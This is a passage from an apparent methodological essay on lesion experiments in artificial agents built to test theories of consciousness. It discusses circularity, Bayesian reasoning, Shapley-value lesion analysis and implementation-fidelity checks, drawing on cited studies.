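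Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, challenges the dilemma by claiming to prove that such substitutions do not exist for a broad class of theories that define consciousness by function. If the proof holds, those theories are not automatically falsified, but strict dependence would still make a theory untestable. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, extends the dilemma to theories based on function. He asks what such a theory would imply about the shortest program that produces the same outputs as the original. If the theory implies something different about the shorter program, he counts it as falsified. If it always implies the same thing, only the outputs matter and the theory is trivial.

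Kleiner and Hoel leave room for a connection that falls between independence and strict dependence, although they know of no current theory or testing method that has it. A testbed author needs a similar connection on a smaller scale. The marker should be related closely enough to the mechanism to count as evidence about it, but it must also be able to diverge from the mechanism, as some of Phua's markers did.

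### Results that the wiring did not fix

Training several agents with the same wiring is a rough way to identify built-in results. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, developed a similar test after a mistake. The study repeatedly fed a language model its own output and found a sudden change in behaviour at a temperature that could be measured to three decimal places. After four months, the change turned out to come from the method, not from any property of language models. Vera Zúñiga recommends changing the model while keeping the method fixed, then changing the method while keeping the model fixed, to see which measurements change.

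Phua trained 20 agents for each main comparison, and the spread of their scores after each lesion is revealing.

| Lesion and marker | Intact average | Lesioned average | Spread after lesion (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-model off: informativeness of confidence | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Workspace off: both reports correct | 99.5% | 0.0% | 0 |
| Workspace halved: both reports correct | 99.5% | 28.1% | 9.7 points |

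Separately trained networks rarely produce identical results, so a spread of zero suggests that training made no difference to the result. It is not conclusive, because agents can also get identical scores when a task is too easy or too hard for all of them. A built-in result can also have a nonzero spread. In the first experiment, accuracy varied from agent to agent, although the wiring guaranteed that the lesion would not change any agent's accuracy.

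The drop to 28.1% at half capacity is the most informative result in the second experiment. Two slots can hold two cues if the agent stores nothing else, so the wiring allowed anything from complete failure to near-perfect success. Phua attributes the drop to the agents' failure to keep both cues in memory and compares it with the limits of human visual memory. The drop is not in doubt, although Phua gives its standardised effect size as 9.70 in the results and 1.65 in the closing discussion. The reported averages and spreads imply a value near 10, so the smaller figure looks like an error.

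However, the agents may have failed because the slots were removed suddenly, rather than because they lacked space. Phua trained them with four slots and removed two afterwards, so the part that chooses actions lost half of the input it had learned to use. In a smaller test with five agents, a simple decoder could identify a stimulus from their internal state about as well with one slot as with four. That test covered a single two-way distinction, so it doesn't show that both cues survived, but it suggests that the agents may have kept information they could no longer use. If agents trained from the start with two slots did much better than 28.1%, the problem would be the sudden change rather than the capacity.

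The third experiment tested the agents with random noise added to the workspace. Phua increased the noise until accuracy on the reports fell to 75%. The agent with only a workspace reached that point when the noise was about 4% as large as the normal signal. Two standard ways of making networks more robust during training did not help. The agent with a self-model stayed above 75% even when the noise was half as large as the signal.

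The agent remained just as robust to noise when Phua turned the self-model off and let the actions draw directly on the noisy workspace. This counts against the obvious explanation, that the self-model filters out the noise. The lesion is more informative than the one that reduced the confidence score to 0.50, because it could have removed the advantage and didn't. Phua accepts that the self-model's compression cannot be the sole cause, but concludes that higher-order mechanisms provide "quality control", which is a stronger claim than this result supports.

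Training may be the cause. Only the agents with self-models had learned to predict whether their own answers were correct, and this may have led them to store the cues in a form that noise disrupts less. Adding the same objective to an agent without a self-model would test this. Robustness also varied among the self-model agents. In a pilot with five of them, two fell below 75% accuracy when the noise was about 17% as large as the signal.

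Phua also tested whether turning the workspace off would make the self-model overconfident, since nothing would then contradict it. The agents' confidence ratings were no longer related to whether their answers were right, and the agents declined to bet on their answers in 13.6% of trials, up from 4.4%. The wiring did not guarantee either result, because the self-model also received input from the agent's ordinary memory and its planned actions. Phua takes the result as evidence against overconfidence, but the agents still bet on about 86% of their answers when their confidence was uninformative, which looks rather like overconfidence.

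The workspace agent also had a surprisingly low complexity score. Neuroscientists sometimes stimulate a person's brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex the response is. It tends to be more complex in conscious people than in people who are deeply asleep or under anaesthesia. Phua ran a similar test on the agents, disturbing their internal states and measuring how hard it was to compress a record of what followed. If more tightly connected systems respond in more complex ways, the workspace agent should have scored highest. It scored 0.33, compared with 0.84 for the agent with no memory and 0.78 for the one with ordinary memory.

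Phua suggests that the workspace makes the parts of the agent change together, so the record becomes repetitive and easier to compress. But part of the gap in scores may reflect a difference in what was measured. As Phua describes the method, it disturbs and records the workspace, which the other two agents lack, so their scores must come from some other part of their internal state. Still, the test took its mechanism from one theory and its marker from the tradition of another, integrated information theory, and the marker could have failed to track the mechanism.

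### Phua's non-circularity controls

Phua also combined several markers into a single score and tested whether it predicted how much an agent's accuracy fell in unfamiliar conditions. The full score used the broadcast index, the informativeness of the confidence ratings, and the difference in complexity between correct and incorrect trials. Agents that scored better on these markers tended to lose more accuracy in unfamiliar conditions.

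Under the heading "Non-Circularity Controls", Phua notes that every agent without a self-model scores about 0.50 on the confidence term, so the term mostly reflects whether an agent has a self-model. Including it would count a fact about the agent's design as a measurement of its behaviour. Phua therefore treats the score without the confidence term as the main one for comparing different designs, but the abstract reports the score that includes it.

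Without the confidence term, the score loses much of its predictive power. The broadcast index explains about 15% of the variation in how much accuracy fell, and the complexity difference adds about 2%. The confidence term would have added another 19%.

The control is sensible but incomplete because the broadcast index has the same flaw. Phua sets the index to zero for any agent without a working workspace, while an intact workspace agent scores about 0.65, very close to the maximum for four slots. The index therefore mostly reflects whether an agent has a workspace, just as the confidence term mostly reflects whether it has a self-model. Comparing only agents with intact workspaces would remove the influence of the design, but the index would hardly vary among them, so it could predict very little.

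## Can a result that follows from the design still be informative?

A hard-line critic could reject every lesion result from a built agent, including the ones that Phua did not expect. The critic would argue that the agent does only what its program makes it do, so the code already determined the result and nobody learned anything by running the experiment.

That argument is too broad, because every output of a deterministic program follows from its code and inputs. Someone can write a short program to find the billionth digit of pi and still not know the digit until the program finishes. Sanyal's agent chooses at random between equally good actions, but the random numbers come from a seed, and the same seed always produces the same choices. If nobody could learn from such results, computer simulations, including those used to forecast the weather, would be useless.

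### What counts as foreseeable

Deriving a built-in result in advance must mean finding a shortcut to it, because working through a program's steps with pencil and paper is just a slow way of running the program. For Sanyal's loop the shortcut is a few lines of algebra, and for Phua's agents with the workspace shut off it is inspecting the wiring diagram. The agents with half a workspace had a 28.1% success rate, and Phua had to run them to get that figure because it has no obvious shortcut.

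A builder may be surprised by the size of a drop, but only because they skipped the algebra. Calculating the drop would have taken less work than running the experiment.

A result can be hard to predict without being worth having, though. It may be impossible to predict which square of the grid an agent will occupy at step 87, but the answer wouldn't change anyone's view of anything. It also matters whether rival hypotheses predicted different results. A predictable result can meet this condition when the prediction rests on an assumption that someone doubts. Sanyal's drop was predictable if his program works as he describes, so a reader who isn't sure that it does can learn something from the run.

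### One drop as evidence for two claims

Some invented numbers make the difference easier to see. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that Sanyal's code is faulty, meaning that the loop doesn't work as described or the lesion fails to remove it. Suppose also that a faulty program would show the reported drop 5% of the time, and a sound one 95% of the time. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

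$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{drop}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.05}{0.10 \times 0.05 + 0.90 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.005}{0.860} \approx 0.006$$

The reader's suspicion falls from 10% to about 0.6%. If the signal had not dropped, the same rule would have raised that suspicion to 68%, so the lesion test could have seriously weakened Sanyal's case.

Now take the claim that a loop of this kind matters to sentience, and suppose the reader gives it a 20% chance. Whether Humphrey is right about animals makes no difference to what Sanyal's program does. The drop is therefore equally likely if the claim is true and if it is false. With the numbers above, that likelihood is 0.86 in both cases:

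$$P(\text{matters} \mid \text{drop}) = \frac{0.20 \times 0.86}{0.20 \times 0.86 + 0.80 \times 0.86} = 0.20$$

The reader ends up where they started, and would have done so from any other starting point.

| Claim (illustrative numbers) | Probability before | Chance of drop if true | Chance of drop if false | Probability after a drop | Probability after no drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The code is faulty | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.68 |
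| The loop matters to sentience | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The circularity objection is right about the bottom row and wrong about the one above it.

The result in the top row depends on the 0.05 being right. A lesion that never took effect would produce no drop, but many other faults would still allow one. For example, a program with twice the intended loop gain would show a larger drop. If the reader checks only whether the signal fell, and half of all plausible faults would let it fall, the probability of a fault comes down only to about 5.5%. Checking the size of the drop helps, because if the lesion had left part of the loop working, the signal would not have matched the level that the equations predict without feedback.

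Physicists use the same reasoning when they calibrate an instrument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* gives the example of checking a new spectrometer against the Balmer series, a known set of lines in hydrogen's spectrum. Physicists learn nothing new about hydrogen from seeing the lines, but if the lines were missing, they would have good reason to distrust the instrument.

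A result that follows from a system's design can also test models of that system, even though it reveals nothing new about the system itself. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, researchers built an artificial circuit with two areas, A and B, and no connection from B back to A. Switching B off therefore could not change the circuit's rate of successful responses. They then used network models reconstructed from the circuit to predict the effect of switching B off. One kind of model wrongly predicted that every trial would become a success. Another kind, with more biological constraints, came much closer to the correct answer of no change.

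### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo reaches a similar verdict without assigning probabilities to hypotheses. She argues that passing a test supports a claim only if the test is severe, meaning that the claim would probably have failed it if the claim were false. With the invented numbers above, Sanyal's lesion is a severe test of whether his code contains a working loop, because a faulty program would have failed it 95% of the time. The lesion doesn't test whether the loop matters to sentience, because the same result would have been just as likely if the loop didn't matter.

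A test is severe only with respect to a particular mistake, so it helps to ask which mistake it could have caught. *Philosophy of Scientific Experiment* (2023), a post on Mayo's blog, discusses the view of some philosophers that a reliable effect can justify belief in a real entity even without a true theory of it, and whether this view blurs the difference between inferring a real effect and inferring a real entity. In Sanyal's case, the effect is a fall in the signal when he cuts the loop, and the entity would be an ipsundrum, Humphrey's self-sustaining pattern. A reader can accept the effect and still deny that the agent has an ipsundrum, especially because the loop is too weak to sustain a signal by itself.

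The post's example of a stronger inference is the physicist Jean Perrin's work on Brownian motion, the jiggling of tiny particles in a fluid. Perrin drew on experiments with 13 distinct phenomena, and it would have been a strange coincidence if they had all just happened to agree. Sanyal used 20 seeds in his main assays, but these are 20 runs of one program. Agreement among them can rule out a lucky seed but not a mistake that every run shares.

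### Surprise in models and experiments

Economists have a similar worry about their mathematical models. Morgan (2005), in *Experiments versus models*, argues that models and laboratory experiments can both surprise their users, but only experiments can confound them. A model's builder chose everything that went into it, so even an unexpected result can, in principle, be traced to those choices. An experiment on real people can produce a pattern that no existing theory explains.

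Her main example is a classroom market that the economist Edward Chamberlin ran in the 1940s. He gave his students cards that set price limits for buyers and sellers, taken from a standard model of supply and demand, and let them bargain. The average price was lower than the model predicted, and the number of sales was higher. Chamberlin began to doubt that markets tend towards equilibrium. If his rules had forced the students to trade at the model's prices, he would have got the predicted equilibrium and learned nothing about markets.

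Morgan concludes that an experiment whose rules settle the participants' behaviour can neither confirm nor refute a theory. She suggests that designers ask, "Where is the potential for independent action in the experiment?" Modellers face a similar danger, which Marcel Boumans calls built-in justification, when they put so many known facts into a model that its later agreement with the facts is no achievement.

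The question also applies well to testbeds. Sanyal's loop could only return a fixed fraction of the signal. Phua's trained agents were less constrained, and some of their results went against expectation.

Morgan's distinction between models and experiments is harder to apply here. She thinks experiments support stronger conclusions about the world because they use the same materials as the world, which in economics means real people making real decisions. A grid-world agent and an animal are made of very different materials, so by her standard a lesion in the agent is weak evidence about animals. But if the question is how trained neural networks behave, a trained network is the kind of system being studied, and lesioning one is closer to an experiment than to a model. Its builder can in principle trace any result to the weights, but the result may cast doubt on a good deal of theory before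 the builder has done so.

### A reading network that made two kinds of mistake

Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice published an early example in 1991. They studied deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage. Its defining symptom is the semantic error, such as reading RIVER as "ocean". Nearly all patients who make semantic errors also make visual ones, such as reading SCANDAL as "sandals", and nobody had a good explanation for why the two occur together. One proposal was that patients had several separate deficits, which occurred together because the relevant brain areas are close to each other.

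Hinton and Shallice trained a network to produce the meaning of a word from its spelling, then damaged it. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep dyslexia*, report that the damaged network made semantic errors, visual errors, and errors that were both. Damage to almost any part of the network produced this mixture, although the location of the damage affected the proportions of these errors, according to lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh.

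The designers had trained the network to read correctly and had not specified how it should fail. The result also bore on an ongoing dispute about whether the two kinds of error needed two separate deficits. If they did, damage in one place should have produced only one kind, but a single lesion in the network produced both.

The explanation lies in attractors, the stable patterns of activity into which a network settles. Here each attractor corresponds to the meaning of a word. Imagine a landscape with a valley for each word, and a ball whose starting point on the slopes depends on the spelling. Words that look alike start the ball in similar places, but in the intact network the ridges between valleys still send it the right way. Damage moves the ridges, and Plaut and Shallice (1991) show in *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia* how the network can then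 read CAT as "cot". Words with similar meanings have neighbouring valleys, so a small shift can also send the ball into the valley of a related word.

Given this picture, the result looks almost inevitable, which raises the question of whether anyone could have predicted it. Several researchers had tried to predict from intuition how damaged networks would behave. Plaut and Shallice (1993) called such predictions "somewhat suspect" without a simulation, because so many units interact at once. They also thought that even the successful simulation left its underlying principles unclear.

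To find those principles, they varied the network's architecture and training procedure and extended it to produce the sounds of words, partly to check that the result did not depend on one arbitrary design choice. They identified four properties that let the network reproduce the disorder. Three are general features of such networks: spelling and meaning are each spread over many units, the network learns by gradually correcting errors, and word meanings form attractors.

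The fourth property is that concrete words have richer meanings than abstract ones, an assumption Plaut and Shallice took from earlier theories. It helps explain why patients read words like TABLE more easily than words like JUSTICE. Giving concrete words richer meanings partly builds that advantage into the network, so its success in reproducing this symptom is less impressive than its mixture of errors.

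Not every patient shows the mixture of semantic and visual errors. Plaut and Shallice mention three who made semantic errors in reading but few or no visual ones, though they note that at least two may have had trouble producing words rather than reading them. But *Attractor dynamics in word recognition* reports that people without brain damage make both kinds of error when they try to recognise degraded words. The network makes the same combination of errors when its input is degraded, without a lesion. This is stronger support than another lesion would have been, because it concerns different people and a different manipulation.

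### Transistors that seemed to belong to one game

Hinton and Shallice's result was hard to foresee and separated two hypotheses. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, produced results that were just as hard to guess but much less useful. They applied the usual methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a near-identical version, in Atari's games console. Engineers had already worked out the chip's complete wiring from microscope images, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it, remove its 3,510 transistors one at a time, and check whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

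Removing any one of 1,565 transistors from the chip made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. A researcher who followed the usual logic of lesion studies might conclude that a transistor whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong is specific to that game.

Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and none of them is specialised for any game. A lesion could still stop just one game if no other game happened to need the lost operation while starting up. Single-game lesions could therefore occur in a chip with or without specialised transistors, so finding some does not help to decide which kind of chip it is. Jonas and Kording also thought the pattern was unlikely to carry over to other games.

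Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more meaningful if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation. Starting a game involves many operations at once, and they recorded only whether the game appeared. Their study is much more informative about the lesion method than about the chip. Students of electrical engineering already know how a processor works, so Jonas and Kording could see how far the method fell short of that knowledge.

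### A loop that mattered because of something else

Removing one part at a time can also mislead in a much smaller system. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Kayson Fakhar and Claus Hilgetag studied a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections that played Space Invaders. They produced it with a procedure modelled on evolution rather than designing the wiring by hand. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human. Its weights stayed fixed throughout the lesion experiments.

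They first disabled each neuron and each connection separately, and had the network play 512 sets of 16 games after each lesion. Among the connections, cutting the one from neuron 0 to itself did the most damage. But disabling neuron 0 altogether, which cut that connection and the neuron's ten others, did almost no harm.

Neuron 0 stands for "no action", and one of the network's inputs strongly excites it. The loop inhibits this neuron. Without the loop, neuron 0 outcompetes the other actions, so the player does nothing and the score collapses. If the connection from that input is also removed, there is nothing to suppress, and the network plays normally again. Evolution could have removed that connection, but instead it added a loop to cancel its effect.

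The following table uses round, invented scores to show the pattern.

| | Troublesome input connected | Troublesome input cut |
|---|---|---|
| **Loop intact** | 300 | 300 |
| **Loop cut** | 100 | 300 |

In the intact network, cutting the loop alone lowers the score by 200 points, while cutting the input alone doesn't lower it. The loop is vital only because of the input, but someone who made only single lesions would miss this and conclude that the input is irrelevant.

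Fakhar and Hilgetag dealt with this by lesioning many combinations of parts and calculating a Shapley value for each part. The idea comes from game theory, where it is a way to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. One imagines adding the parts to an empty network in some order and noting how much the score changes when part $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

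$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\big[v(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}) - v(S_i(R))\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of parts, $R$ is an order, $S_i(R)$ is the set of parts that come before $i$ in that order, and $v$ is the score when only those parts are working. The invented example has two orders. Adding the loop first changes nothing (300 to 300), while adding it after the input raises the score from 100 to 300, so its value is the average of 0 and 200, which is 100. The same calculation gives the input a value of −100, showing a harm that single lesions did not reveal.

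The real network has too many possible orders to try them all, so Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 and tested around 70,000 combinations of lesions. The signs matched those in the example, with a high positive value for the loop and a negative one for the connection from the troublesome input. Neuron 0, which had looked dispensable, now ranked as the most influential.

A second measure would not have exposed the error. Fakhar and Hilgetag also recorded how much each single lesion disturbed the correlations among the neurons' activity. Lesions that disturbed these correlations more tended to lower the score more, which seemed to confirm the single-lesion ranking, but the disturbance had no clear relation to the Shapley values. The two measures agreed because both came from removing one part at a time. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*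 (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) shows that a unit's activity can also be a poor guide to what it contributes.

All these results followed from the network's fixed weights and the game it played, and Fakhar and Hilgetag published the complete wiring diagram. A very careful reader might have noticed the inhibitory loop on the "no action" neuron and guessed its purpose, but would still have needed to know how active the troublesome input was during play. The hard-line critic would have to call the study uninformative, even though it revealed a mistake that researchers could easily make with a real brain.

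Fakhar and Hilgetag recommend using single lesions less to map which part does what, and more to test a definite hypothesis with support from other methods. Sanyal's lesion meets half of this recommendation because it tested a definite hypothesis about what the loop does. His feedback loop is also simple enough that its equations make a hidden partner like the troublesome input unlikely.

### Dependence and explanation

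Even a lesion that correctly identifies what a behaviour depends on may not explain the behaviour. In *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, Gomez-Marin argues that neuroscientists often present a behaviour as explained once they have shown that a circuit is necessary for it, because switching the circuit off stops it, and sufficient, because switching the circuit on produces it. In his view, they have only found out how to stop and start the behaviour. "To intervene is not to explain", he writes, and he cites the microprocessor study as a warning against expecting more data to supply the explanation.

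He adds that both labels depend on circumstances that researchers rarely spell out. A circuit that is sufficient in one laboratory task may do nothing in another, and one that is necessary now may stop being necessary as the brain adapts. *Lost in translation* describes a better way to think about causes in complex systems, in which each factor may be an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a set of factors that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the result.

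The loop in the Space Invaders network fits this description. It can't play the game alone, so it is insufficient. The network can't play properly without the loop when the troublesome input is connected, so the loop is a necessary part of that arrangement. But the arrangement is unnecessary, because a network with neither the input nor the loop plays just as well.

Some philosophers would say that Gomez-Marin separates dependence from explanation too sharply. James Woodward, for example, holds that to explain something is to show how it would have been different if its causes had been different. A lesion supplies one such fact, but the explanation is limited because it covers only two settings of the cause, on and off.

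Gomez-Marin values building more highly. He thinks a model that itself behaves is much more insightful than a model of behaviour. Testbeds are models that behave, and their builders start with the full account neuroscientists are looking for of how the system produces its behaviour. In Sanyal's agent, the equations explain the drop, and the lesion adds evidence that the running program obeys them. The equations also imply, for instance, that halving the loop gain in Ipsundrum would roughly halve the percentage drop, from about 20% to about 10%, which nobody could have inferred from switching the loop off.

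## What does an implementation-fidelity check establish, and how is it done?

Sanyal's equations explain his agent's behavior only if the program follows them. An implementation-fidelity check tests whether it does. In a lesion experiment, such a check can support the claims that the code contains the intended mechanism, that the lesion removes only this mechanism, and that the marker responds when the mechanism changes.

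Some published software does not contain the mechanisms that its documentation lists. *Real Computation or Merely Naming?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited an open-source agent built around a language model. The agent has 25 modules named after ideas from cognitive science, such as "global workspace" and "theory of mind". Eighteen of them compute a value that never reaches any output, and none of the other seven affects what the program does next. The global workspace module, for example, calculates a "consciousness score" without reading what the other modules contain. Chen and colleagues tried 200 different sets of contents, and the score was 0.3867 every time.

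Language-model agents did the first reading of the code, and nobody measured how consistently they judged it. But the agents recorded line numbers for every verdict, and when Chen and colleagues ran experiments on 11 of the modules, no result contradicted a verdict.

A fidelity check cannot show that a mechanism matters outside the testbed or that the theory behind it is true. For example, a program could correctly implement Ptolemy's model, in which the planets circle the Earth on epicycles. It would pass the check, because the code would contain the epicycles and removing one would change a planet's path by the predicted amount, but the model would still be wrong about how the planets move.

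### Write down the mechanism first

A researcher has to describe the mechanism precisely enough that a program could fail to match the description. "A loop that sustains sensation" is too vague, because almost any feedback would qualify. Sanyal's equations are much better because they give the sensor's exact value at every step.

Chen and colleagues asked four questions about each module: what it computes, whether it uses a real algorithm or something simpler such as a table of fixed values, whether the result reaches an output, and what side effects the module has. One module is named after active inference, a theory in which the brain minimises a quantity called free energy. The module calculates a quantity of this kind but has no step that minimises it, and the value did not change over 200 cycles. The module would still have matched a description that mentioned only "free energy".

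They also wrote down 61 predictions before collecting any experimental data. Of these, 53 came true, five failed and three had unclear outcomes. Writing the predictions first matters because someone who has already seen a result can often find a reading of the equations that fits it. Sanyal gives no predicted size for his drop, so anyone who compares it with his equations now already knows the result.

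### Test the switch alone, then in the running agent

A lesion is easiest to test outside the agent. Sanyal's update equations are in a single function, which a researcher can call with made-up values. With feedback disabled and the linear response, the sensor should equal the sensory evidence plus the bias of 0.5, whatever the feedback value. A separate test of the integration switch should show that the integrator copies the sensor exactly when integration is disabled.

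A lesion switch that does nothing is easy to miss because the program keeps running. In the agent that Chen and colleagues audited, an attention module is supposed to adjust other parts of the system, but two of those parts never receive the adjustment because the code uses mismatched names. A lesion switch with this fault would change nothing, and the researcher might conclude that the mechanism was unimportant.

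A part can also work when tested alone but fail in the running program. Chen and colleagues found an example in a second agent, which calculates a version of phi, integrated information theory's measure of how far a system works as a whole. The program includes a test of whether a score is higher than chance would produce. Run separately, the test correctly found no integration in random noise. In the running program, the code that applies the test looks up the relevant history in a list that omits two of the four possible sources. When it finds nothing, it skips the test without reporting it. The running program therefore gave random noise a score of 0.42 to 0.46 and classed it as integrated.

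### Does the lesion reach the planner?

Sanyal's agent uses its update equations both to change its internal state as it moves and to plan. Before each move, it simulates the results of the available actions, scores them and picks the action with the best score. If a programmer wrote the equations out twice and later changed only one copy, the agent would plan with a false model of itself.

Sanyal avoided this by using one function, `ipsundrum_step`, for both jobs in the two variants with the loop. He writes that this ensures "ablation fidelity". That seems right for comparisons between variants, because each planner uses the same dynamics as its agent.

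The function is pure, so its output depends only on the values passed to it. It keeps no record of an earlier lesion, so when a lesion is made partway through a run, both the live code and the planner have to pass the function the lesion setting at every step. Sanyal describes the lesion settings but does not specify whether the planner receives them.

Anyone with the code could check whether the lesion affects the planner by lesioning Ipsundrum, holding it still with no stimulus, and comparing the planner's prediction with the sensor's next reading. The sensor should read 0.50, and a lesioned planner would predict the same. An intact planner would predict about 0.60 within a step or two, given the loop gain of about 0.2 that Sanyal's results imply.

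This fault would be hard to detect from the agent's behaviour. An intact planner would overestimate the signal by roughly the same amount for every action, so it might still rank the same action first. The drops Sanyal reports would probably still appear too, since they concern the live signal. The fault would matter more for any claim about how a lesioned agent behaves.

If the live agent and the planner share a function that contains an error, both will make the same mistake and will agree perfectly. To catch it, a researcher can independently write a second program from the equations, give both programs the same inputs and compare the results step by step.

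### Sham runs and agents without the target

A program with a fixed seed allows a stricter sham comparison than an animal does. Researchers don't expect a sham-operated animal to behave identically to an untouched one, but the program's sham run should match an untouched run digit for digit. Any difference between the two runs is a side effect of the lesion procedure.

A sham does not reveal every side effect of disabling a module. One of the modules that Chen and colleagues audited, a memory, resets the random-number generator that the whole program shares. In their experiment, this changed the output of unrelated code from 0.3238 to 0.5356. Disabling the memory would also stop the resets, so other modules that use random numbers would behave differently, and the researcher might mistakenly attribute those changes to the memory itself. A sham would not reveal this mistake, because it leaves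 the memory running normally. Giving each module its own generator would prevent this mistake.

Another control is to lesion an agent that lacks the target. Sanyal's lesion had no effect on ReCoN, which suggests that the lesion code doesn't damage anything ReCoN shares with the other variants. But ReCoN also lacks the rule that keeps the perception script repeating, so this result doesn't rule out damage to that rule. A closer control would be an Ipsundrum agent whose feedback gain and integration constant are zero from the start. It would have everything except a working loop, so a lesion that damages only the loop should leave its signal unchanged.

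The researcher can also test the lesioned agent on a task that doesn't need the lesioned part. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) reports such a test on a small language model whose modules exchange information only through a workspace. One module stores who holds each object, and another stores where each person is. "Where is the football?" needs both modules, while a question about where Jeff is needs only one. Switching the workspace off reduced accuracy by 69 to 78 percentage points on questions that needed both modules, and by at most 2.3 points on the others. The modules could evidently still read their own memories and answer questions.

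Sanyal has a similar aim in his follow-up agent, which can help a partner in need. He argues that if a lesion stops the helping, he can attribute the loss to the channel he cut rather than to a change in the task's reward.

### Predict the size and timing of the effect

A faulty program may also show a decline, so checking the size of the drop is a stronger test than checking only that a drop occurred. In Sanyal's agent, the loop gain predicts the size, and the equations also predict the timing. Without feedback, the sensor should fall to 0.50 in a single step, so a slower decline would suggest that something else was still feeding it. Sanyal reports the total area over 150 steps, and a decline lasting only a few steps would barely change that total.

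Researchers can find out how well a check catches errors by adding some on purpose, which is called seeding faults. The table shows predictions, not test results, for a few such faults. They are calculated from Sanyal's equations, assuming a linear response, no stimulus and an intended loop gain of 0.2.

| Seeded fault | Signal before lesion | Signal after lesion | Drop | Planner's prediction after lesion |
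|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.625 | 0.500 | 20% | 0.500 |
| Switch never reaches the loop | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0% | 0.625 |
| Planner ignores the switch | 0.625 | 0.500 | 20% | about 0.60 |
| Second route carries half the feedback | 0.625 | 0.556 | 11% | 0.556 |
| Gain of 0.7 pushes the signal to its ceiling | 1.000 | 0.500 | 50% | 0.500 |

Checking only whether the signal fell would reveal the dead switch but miss the other three faults. Checking the size of the drop would also reveal the second route and the signal at its ceiling. Another clue that the signal was at its ceiling would be that raising the gain further didn't change the drop, which would stay at 50% for any gain of 0.5 or more. The planner fault produces exactly the right drop, so it can be detected only by checking the planner's predictions.

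Sometimes a researcher can predict a limit on a score but not its exact value. For example, He and Wu proved that with the workspace off, their model's answer can depend only on the question and the answering module's memory. On their test questions, the best possible guesser with only that information would score 46–53%. A score well above this would have shown that the switch was faulty or that they had failed to close a route for other information.

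The models scored 21–27%, about what guessing among four answers would give. The lesion therefore did more harm than the missing information can explain. He and Wu conclude that the models had learned to depend on the workspace more than the design required. The zeros may also have been an unfamiliar input that disrupted the answering module. The small loss on questions that needed only one module is evidence against this, but it is not conclusive, because the workspace may affect the answering module differently on the two kinds of question.

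### Look for other routes

Phua designed the second experiment so that the cues could reach the agent's decisions only through the workspace. Phua also audited the trained agents and reported median gradient norms of about 78 to 175 through the workspace. In a test for leakage around the workspace, 0% of decisions changed.

A gradient measures how much an output changes in response to a tiny change in an input, in this case the contents of the workspace. If the gradient's norm is 100, changing the contents by 0.01 could change the output by up to about 1. Values this far from zero show that the workspace's contents could affect the output, but not that the agent was making good use of them. They may even be a bad sign, because steep gradients could be part of the reason the workspace agent was very sensitive to noise in Phua's third experiment.

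The leakage result is harder to assess. Phua calls the test "trunk isolation". The trunk is the ordinary part of the network, so the test presumably measured how often changing the trunk's input flipped the decision. Phua refers readers to the methods section, but that section does not describe the audit. The labels T1 and T3 for the two tests also imply a T2, but Phua gives no result for it.

Phua doesn't give the number of decisions tested either. If none of 1,000 decisions flipped, the true flip rate would probably be below 0.3%, but if none of 30 flipped, it could be almost 10%. The test also needs a positive control, because a broken test would give 0% too. One option is to run it on agents whose ordinary memory does receive the cues, since their decisions should flip.

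Phua's behavioural results provide some independent support. With the workspace shut off, the agents were 14.1% accurate when they had to report, about the 14.3% expected from choosing at random among seven actions. If useful information had leaked around the workspace, accuracy should have been higher.

He and Wu did run positive controls for their own main test, which replaces a message between modules with one from a different input. In one example, the first input says that Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. The second says that Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. They insert the second input's message about the football into the first. If the receiving module ignores the message, it will still answer "room". If the message already contains the finished answer, the module will pass on "kitchen". If the message only names Bill, and the module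 looks him up in its own memory, it will answer "hospital".

This test was checked on four small networks built for the purpose, two that could only pass on finished answers and two that had to look answers up. It classified all 4,096 cases correctly.

They then applied it to two models with a second route between the modules. They had switched the workspace off for half of the training examples, so the models had learned to manage without it. Both models still used the workspace, even though the other route could largely replace it. Inserting a message from another input changed 76 answers to the "hospital" kind in one model and 134 in the other, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of a matching size. Switching the workspace off after training reduced the number of correct answers out of 512 by only 22 and 6, which on its own could easily suggest that the workspace did almost nothing.

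Critics of testbeds worry about the opposite fault. A second route can make a lesion look harmless even though the mechanism was working before it, so a small drop in a marker does not by itself show that a component was idle.

### Put the component back

If the lesion caused the drop, the marker should recover when the researcher switches the component back on. If the marker doesn't recover, the lesion may have done lasting damage, or the marker may have been falling anyway. Sanyal's equations predict that Ipsundrum's signal would rise from 0.50 to about 0.60 within a step or two, then climb more gradually to about 0.63 as the integrator catches up. Sanyal doesn't report such a run, although it would need only a small change to the existing experiment.

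Restoring one piece at a time can also show how an intervention works. He and Wu left the inserted message in place but restored the receiving module's original memory queries, which determine what it looks up. The model's original output returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. They then kept the original message and inserted only the altered queries, which reproduced the inserted message's effect, again in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. The message therefore acts almost entirely by changing what the module looks up.

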